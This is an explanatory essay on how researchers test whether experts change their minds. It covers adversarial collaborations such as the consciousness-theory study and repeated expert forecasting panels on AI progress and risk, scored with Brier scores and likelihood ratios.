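The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did most to promote the method, and the usual model is a study he published in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the mistake disappears when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. He also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including anyone who was either, so he proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are". Kahneman expected only the second to work.

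Mellers acted as arbiter. The mistake appeared in some versions of the frequency question and not in others, and the two men wrote separate comments on what this meant. Their paper also recommended a procedure:

1. The opponents agree on a test, and each looks for results that would change their mind at least somewhat.
2. Each says how they would interpret an unwelcome result, and the arbiter writes it down so that nobody can misremember it.
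3. The arbiter keeps the data, settles disputes about the design, and can publish with one side if the other pulls out.
4. Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
5. They publish together, adding separate comments of limited length if they still disagree.

The second round of experiments is needed because people who dislike a result quickly think of reasons the test was unfair. Kahneman first noticed this about 40 years ago, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were both studying. He later joked that an inconvenient result raises a scientist's IQ by 15 points. By 2022 he had concluded that "People don't change their minds," as he put it in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*.

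He was soon a partial exception himself. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data, again with Mellers's help, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off as income rises only among the least happy fifth or so. Kahneman accepted that his old questions had measured unhappiness well but hardly measured differences among happy people. This was probably easier to accept because both men turned out to be partly right.

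### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed mainly by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that the brain processes most information unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when a network of brain areas takes it up and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, in a sudden burst of activity called *ignition*. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is a central part of this network.

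Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and derives what kind of physical system could have them. According to the theory, the parts of such a system influence one another so closely that nobody can fully describe it as a set of separate parts. A quantity called phi measures how integrated a system is in this sense. IIT's supporters think the best candidate in the brain is a densely connected region towards the back.

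In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the project, brought 14 people to Seattle to plan the tests. They also considered a third theory, but left it for another project because they could not find predictions that clearly separated it from GNWT. Three researchers from outside both camps, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led the work. Over the following months the theorists worked out new predictions, and the group, known as the Cogitate Consortium, registered them along with rules for passing and failing.

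The results are in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear one at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when they saw either of two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. With those targets, the letters were irrelevant to the task, but participants could still see them clearly. This let the researchers separate seeing a picture from acting on it.

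No single technique shows both where and when the brain is active, so the consortium used three. It scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates activity well but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but less exact about location. It also recorded activity in 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Supporters of the theories took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For the MRI and MEG groups, the researchers refined their methods on a third of the data, then ran the final tests on the rest.

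| Question | IIT's prediction and the result | GNWT's prediction and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Mainly at the back, with the front adding nothing: **held** | In the prefrontal cortex too: **held** for the category of picture, but not for which face or object it was, and barely for which way it faced |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back continues as long as the picture does: **held** for category, but not for the direction it faced | Ignition at the front when the picture appears and again when it vanishes: **held** for the first, **failed** for the second |
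| Which areas become synchronized? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts: **failed** | The front and the areas that recognize faces or objects, briefly: **failed** on the registered measure, **held** on an exploratory one |

The missing second ignition was GNWT's clearest failure. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of responses, though 123 responded when a picture appeared. A looser, exploratory analysis found one electrode that showed the pair. The method could detect the pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas.

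GNWT's result on the first question was also weaker than it looks. A computer using the electrode data could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from the prefrontal cortex and over 95% from the back of the brain. But under the registered rule, a theory had to pass for both the category of a picture and the direction it faced. The only sign of direction in the prefrontal cortex came from MEG, at 35% accuracy against 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

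IIT's supporters had agreed with the consortium that its prediction on that question was not critical, so a failure would have counted little against the theory. By conservation of expected evidence, its success should not count much for the theory either. IIT's second prediction was critical and it passed, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity for as long as the picture was shown.

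### How each side responded

The consortium presented the results in New York in June 2023, on a chart that marked successes in green and failures in red. That evening Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, conceded a bet he had made 25 years earlier with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would have found the neural basis of consciousness by then. Neither camp gave up its theory. Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, told the audience that the results corroborated IIT's overall claim. Dehaene joked that he would follow Kahneman's advice, and pointed to the ignition he had predicted for pictures that did not matter to the task.

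Dehaene suspected that the second ignition was missing because people's minds had wandered by the time the picture vanished. GNWT's side had partly allowed for this in the published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), where they expected this ignition only "if this offset is consciously detected". But the rule for passing and failing contained no such condition. In a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene said plainly that the prediction had not worked, but called it "NOT a core prediction". The consortium counts the failure as the most substantial challenge to his theory under the criteria his side had approved.

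To his credit, Dehaene also tested this excuse, in a new experiment with Melloni and two colleagues. When people have to respond to two things in quick succession, the second response is usually late, as if it had to wait for the first. If a picture occupies the workspace, people should therefore be slower to judge a sound that comes straight after it. They were slower after a picture appeared, even when it required no response, but hardly any slower after one vanished. This fits his explanation. However, the test relies on this delay as a sign of consciousness, and IIT's supporters could reply that people go on seeing a picture after it stops demanding their attention.

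GNWT's supporters also complain that the experiment used only pictures that people could clearly see. According to *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, it therefore could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. They describe the design fairly, and Dehaene had preferred another experiment from the start, in which people play a game like Tetris and sometimes fail to notice faces and objects that appear. In 2023 the researchers expected the results of that experiment the following year, but in July 2026 McQueen and Müller wrote that the results were still being released.

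Dehaene has not visibly changed his position on the missing detail in the prefrontal cortex. He thinks the recordings were too coarse to pick it up, and cites studies of single neurons in monkeys that did find such detail. *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience* (Dehaene, 2026) still lists as one of his theory's main predictions that the workspace contains a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of.

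IIT's supporters mainly blamed the electrodes for the missing synchrony. Only 12 were in the early visual areas that mattered most for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. In their written reply, they also objected that the consortium had included electrodes the registered plan would have left out. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The researchers did find some synchrony at lower frequencies, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, so changing the predicted frequency would not support the claim that synchrony lasts as long as the experience.

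The complaint about electrodes can be tested in animals, where researchers can place them much more densely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, one of GNWT's developers. If synchrony is still brief in those animals, IIT's supporters will need a different explanation.

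Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen one way that both sides could keep their theories despite unfavorable results. The experiment tested where and when the brain is active, and did not measure phi or test the mathematics of the workspace. A theorist can therefore link the theory to a different part of the brain and keep its core. Lakatos thought such changes were reasonable as long as they led to new predictions that came true. Dehaene's experiment with sounds is a modest example of such a prediction, while IIT's appeal to other frequencies has not yet produced one.

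### Deciding beforehand how much a result should count

When Dehaene says that the second ignition was not a core prediction, he in effect claims that its absence is weak evidence against his theory. Nobody can check this, because the registered rules specified which results would challenge each theory but not by how much. In 2023 Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed a remedy called *Bayesian adversarial collaboration*. Each side states in advance how strongly its theory predicts each possible result, ideally by turning the theory into a statistical model. The result then determines the likelihood ratio, which sets the size of the update.

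Suppose GNWT's supporters had said a second ignition was 90% likely if their theory was right, and everyone had agreed it was 30% likely if the theory was wrong. Its absence would then be seven times as likely if the theory was wrong (70% against 10%), and an undecided observer's confidence in the theory should fall from 50% to 12.5%. If the supporters had considered the prediction peripheral and said 60%, the ratio would be only 1.75, and the observer's confidence should fall to 36%. But with the lower figure, the appearance of a second ignition would also have favoured the theory less, by a ratio of 2 instead of 3.

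Corcoran and his colleagues think that adversarial collaborations have focused too much on refuting theories outright. If researchers instead score each theory by its likelihood (how probable it made the results), even an indecisive experiment contributes to each theory's score, and they can combine the scores across many studies. They can also calculate in advance which experiment should be most informative, much as the AI risk study ranked its questions by value of information.

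The numbers would be hard to get because GNWT has no exact prediction for how often ignition should occur. Its supporters would have to use their own judgment, and they would have an incentive to hedge. They would also have to put a probability on every excuse they might want later, such as wandering minds, which would at least bring the excuses out early. Agreeing on numbers does not make people abide by them, as Tetlock found with his hedgehogs, but it does let everyone else see how far the results fall short.

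### Agreeing on what to measure

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, others think both sides are about equally rigid, and a third group thinks rigidity is found mostly at the political extremes. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), Bowes, Clark and colleagues brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

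They listed 44 ways in which earlier studies had measured rigidity and removed any that one of them considered flawed. This left only how far people revise a belief when they see evidence. A test of this could still favour one side, so they tried out matched pairs of political claims on about 2,000 people. One pair, for instance, was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator who had published nothing for any of the three views, and had no part in the design, analysed the data.

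The two preregistered studies had 6,181 participants. Conservatives revised their beliefs slightly less than liberals, by about 0.05 standard deviations. If one picked a conservative and a liberal at random, the conservative would be more rigid about 51% of the time. People at the political extremes were also slightly more rigid, though less consistently in the first study than in the second.

The adversaries deliberately did not agree beforehand on how large a difference would matter. Believers in conservative rigidity can therefore point to the direction of the result, and believers in symmetry can point to its size. Even so, all the adversaries signed the conclusion that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted. The result applies only to the measure that survived. Giving everyone a veto may also have removed the measures on which the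 camps differ most, which would make a small effect more likely.

Language models can now help prepare these experiments. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined a dispute over how people estimate the share of minority faces in a crowd, with researchers from both camps taking part. The models extracted each side's claims from its papers, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. In two preregistered experiments, participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where the participants lived.

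The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses then converged. Mellers and colleagues did not run a comparable project without AI, so the models may have contributed little to the convergence. The question was also much narrower than the nature of consciousness, and probably mattered less to anyone's reputation.

### Disputes that no experiment can settle

McQueen and Müller adapted the method for philosophy and the foundations of physics, where there is often nothing to measure. In their version, one person defends a theory and the other criticizes it.

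1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would move either of them.
2. The critic explains and defends the strongest version of the theory, while its advocate checks that the account is accurate.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate makes sure that none depends on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers with ideas that the theory's published versions already contain. The two repeat the last two steps as often as necessary.
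5. Either the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate admits that the theory needs something added or revised.

Neither person has to give up their overall view. McQueen and Müller tried this on each other's theories. McQueen had co-developed an IIT-based proposal that consciousness plays a part in quantum physics. They worked through a minimal case with a mediator and found that the proposal would need surprisingly many extra terms in its equations.

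One weakness of the template is that it would leave no record when a theory stands up well to criticism. If the advocate can answer every objection easily, the collaboration has not met its condition for success, so the result would go unpublished, as negative experimental results often do. The participants also decide for themselves whether an argument is new enough to publish, so those who want a paper have a reason to say it is.

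### What onlookers gain

Melloni told the Templeton World Charity Foundation, in *How adversarial collaboration makes better science*, that it is "not even wanted" for the theorists to change their minds. This view has some merit, though it sounds like an excuse. In 2020, Nelson Cowan and colleagues described a years-long collaboration among three laboratories with rival theories of working memory. They did not expect senior researchers to abandon their theories, but they found that the theories had to become more alike because each had to explain the same growing set of results, which all three laboratories accepted as valid.

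The consciousness project also produced findings that people outside the two camps can use. Some earlier experiments had suggested that the prefrontal cortex responds to reporting what one sees rather than to seeing it. The project found a brief prefrontal response even to pictures that had nothing to do with the task. Boly's side doubts that this response is necessary for consciousness, but a theory that doesn't account for it is now harder to defend. The consortium has published its data, so outsiders can check the analyses.

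Many onlookers were unimpressed. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. The New York Times (2025) quotes Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote the letter, as doubting that the results had "done anything to the theories". Lau has his own theory, so he is not a neutral judge. Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree, since several theories share the predictions about where in the brain to look. Confirming those predictions would do little to single out IIT or GNWT, though a failed prediction would count against every theory that made it.

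Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who welcomed the study, thinks the most anyone can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Nobody seems to have measured whether they did. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people, but it does not appear to have asked other consciousness researchers, before and after the results, how probable they thought each theory was.

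## Repeated forecasts by expert panels

In a forecasting panel, researchers ask a group of people for probabilities and then ask them the same questions again some months later, which the consciousness project did not do. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether people changed their minds, even if they didn't say so or notice. Hindsight bias can't distort the comparison, because the researchers keep the original answers.

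Asking the same people each time matters because the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers may partly reflect a change in who answered. Sarma and colleagues also consider it an open question whether such shifts are a response to progress or come from an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. They hope a fixed panel will help distinguish real updates from noise and show which experts update well.

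### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
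|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely and says so expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they say 100% or 60% instead, they expect a worse score of 0.20.

Unlike the score in bits that Christiano used, the Brier score can be no worse than 1, so it penalises forecasters who thought an event almost impossible only slightly more than those who thought it very unlikely. If the event happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second forecaster gave it a probability 20 times lower. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of unlikely disasters will score very well in most years,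 so researchers compare people on the same questions, or against a simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change for four months in 2022. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and later in mixed teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

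The specialists ended up putting the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. They suspect that people look mainly for evidence that supports their own view when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The smaller 2023 study of AI risk was meant to find out why the two groups still disagreed so much.

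By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
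| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the olympiad alone, the experts earn 1.9 bits more credit than the superforecasters. Adding up all four results would give about six bits, but that would count one surprise several times, because the same general progress in AI raised all the scores.

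On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The superforecasters were closer both times. They seem to expect less change than experts do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalls but less accurate when it advances quickly.

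Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

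The organizers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. There were so few questions, only some of them about AI, that a modest link could have gone undetected. The specialists, who were also the more worried group, did better on the AI questions, but this compares only two groups on one unexpected development.

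More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The experts will score 3.2 bits more than the superforecasters if he does, and about 0.12 bits less if he doesn't.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so their answers don't show how they reacted to it. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

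The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write down their reasons. When the question asks for a quantity, they give the values they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. These answers make it possible to separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and each accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. In summer 2025, the panel had forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers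 of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts twice as much as the experts did, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of organized persuasion in 2022 had not narrowed the gap nearly as much, but the question then was about extinction, and people can agree that AI will matter enormously while disagreeing about whether it will cause human extinction.

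The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. If these shares describe the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. The large moves alone are therefore weak evidence of a trend, and the rise in the average may come more from many small adjustments. Some of the large moves are probably noise as well, since people who gave a hasty low answer in 2025 would tend to give a higher one in 2026 whatever had happened in between. The institute could measure this noise by asking some panelists the same question twice within a week or so.

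The next two waves do not seem to have repeated any forecasts, but they contain something close to a statement of what would change the experts' minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimate the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives it a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. For 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%. Without either assumption, the median for 2050 is 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The experts have therefore estimated how much more worried they would be after a few years of rapid progress, and the panel can check in 2030 whether they are.

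The tenth wave applied the same method to good outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Both waves ended by early July 2026, before the year's most surprising results in mathematics.

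### Events that overtook the panel

Some of the panel's forecasts have already turned out too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was a smaller leap than it looked, because the test had only 15 hard problems. The previous best models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

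The same thing happened in the eighth wave. The experts' median forecast for the longest programming task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, checked more of these forecasts in October. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected 75% by 2030. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd belongs to the panel he is assessing, and he mostly checked questions about capabilities and revenue. He adds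 that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

The panel's largest miss was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, it forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis that November with a mathematician's guidance, which still counts because the question includes substantial assistance.

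If the question resolves yes in time for all three dates, the median expert's Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts had thought the result more likely than not by 2040, or that they had given it a one in five chance by the end of the decade. The second description is fairer, since the proofs came 14 years before 2040. But the 10% forecast for 2027 may reflect the prize's rules as much as the experts' views on the mathematics. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and several panelists said this made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became.

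The panelists' written reasons are more informative than the medians. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might finish within a year and a half. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but OpenAI published the solution. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the current kind of language model could not do creative mathematics, or that success would need "entirely new architectures". The first claim turned out to be wrong. People can still argue about the second, as they did about o3, but the panel knows who made it and can ask them what they think now.

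Other forecasters did no better. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. A year earlier, Grace and colleagues' respondents had in effect said about 2050, so on this question the typical researcher's forecast had moved slightly further from the actual date.

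No newer forecast by the panel on this question appears to have been published. The prize question is no longer much use, but the institute could repeat the question about AI's importance in 2040, or the one about AGI, to see how much the solution of two Millennium Prize problems changed the views of panelists who had thought them out of reach.

### What a panelist's answer means

In November 2025 readers noticed that the institute had misdescribed one of its results. Murphy and colleagues had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

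These are different questions. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives that scenario no chance of winning the vote. Another may think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%. A scenario can also be the best match of the three even if most of its details don't come true. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to refer to the share of panelists.

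The institute asked in this way because nobody can measure "general AI progress" directly, and a vote at least produces a definite answer. Similarly, its median AGI forecast of 2050 is for the year in which most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so it includes any time they take to accept it. If experts are slow to change their minds, a late date could be accurate even if AGI had arrived much earlier.

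A second dispute was over what forecasters think an event would mean. In early 2026 the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on its benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of the same people had written that such a win would mean little. The benchmark compares AI with a human score from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and share prices, and tests new models every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it quotes the written reasons fairly. The date someone predicts for an event doesn't show whether the event would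 change their mind, and for these forecasters it apparently would not. By September 2026 the institute already said the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The panel's experts might have been too cautious because most of them do not expect AGI soon. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tended to expect it sooner. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

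| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
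| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents forecast the benchmarks well. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and one clearly missed, on Cybench, where AI scored 20 points more than they expected. But even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. Some of the error came from a starting figure that was a few months out of date. Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure and the fastest growth respondents commonly assumed, the revenue forecast would still have been only about $19 billion.

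About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped unexpectedly from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the news improved the forecasts, although people slightly overreacted. McDiarmid's psychologists underreacted, but they were judging a dry table of replication results rather than widely discussed news.

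People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can predict the same scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, disagree in this way. This may also explain why accuracy on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to people's views of the distant future.

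The organizers have repeated the exercise, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. If enough of the same people answer, the results will show whether those whose revenue forecasts were furthest off changed their forecasts most.

### Whether forecasting moderates opinions

Making forecasts might change people even before the results are known. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes argued in 2019 that a forecasting tournament makes people turn slogans into probabilities and consider how they could be wrong. They found that taking part was associated with holding more moderate political attitudes and attributing more moderate views to the other side.

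More moderate opinions are not always more accurate, however. To be more accurate, a superforecaster who gave the olympiad gold a 2.3% chance needed to move towards an opinion that many people in 2022 considered extreme. The finding also concerns general attitudes towards politics. In the 2022 tournament, people had months to discuss specific probabilities of extinction, but the two groups' estimates stayed apart.

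Arguments on their own seem to move newcomers more than people who know the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard bookshop's public event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from a moderator and the audience. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

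The sample was ten self-described experts at a book event, not a panel of AI researchers, and two changes out of ten could easily be chance. The survey also used wide ranges, so someone could have moved from 41% to 59% without changing their answer. Soares helped to write the study, and some of the audience may have felt expected to give a higher figure. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that experts are stubborn, because they had probably heard most of the arguments before and should already have taken them into account.

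### Learning or following the news

The experts' average of 8.06 instead of 7.86 could mean that they had learned something about AI or been influenced by the mood of the past nine months. Following the news is reasonable up to a point, because most evidence reaches people that way, but they may also react to its tone or to each other. In the Delphi method, an older technique that researchers have also applied to AI, experts see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own, so their views can converge without any new evidence. LEAP's experts can read the panel's published results, which may have a similar effect.

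Under conservation of expected evidence, panelists should already have made any revision that people can predict. A steady rise in forecasts from wave to wave is therefore a sign that the panelists react too little to new evidence each time. Two waves are too few to reveal such a pattern, so more would help. The panel's repeated underestimates of benchmarks and revenue suggest that it does react too little, at least on those subjects.

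Repeated forecasts can also reveal the opposite fault, changing one's mind too often. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that people who update correctly must, on average, become more certain as their forecasts change. For a probability p, uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is also the Brier score that a person expects to get. The squares of all the changes in a forecast should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. If someone goes from 60% to 40% and back, twice, the squared changes add up to 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but the uncertainty is still 0.24, as it was at the start. One person might do this for good reasons, but if a whole panel did, its members would be reacting to noise.

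Neither test shows whether people learn from their own mistakes. The institute would have to compare individual panelists to find out. They all saw roughly the same news, but only some had expected it. If people are learning from their mistakes, those whose forecasts were least accurate should have revised their wider views most. If they are following the general mood, everyone's views should have shifted by about the same amount. The institute has the forecasts it needs for this comparison, but does not appear to have published the result. It has said that it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe.

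Panels of language models can produce forecasts faster than panels of people. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic risks in close to real time. It can repeat a question as often as anyone likes. But companies replace their models every few months, so a forecast may change because the panel has changed, which is the problem a fixed panel was meant to solve.

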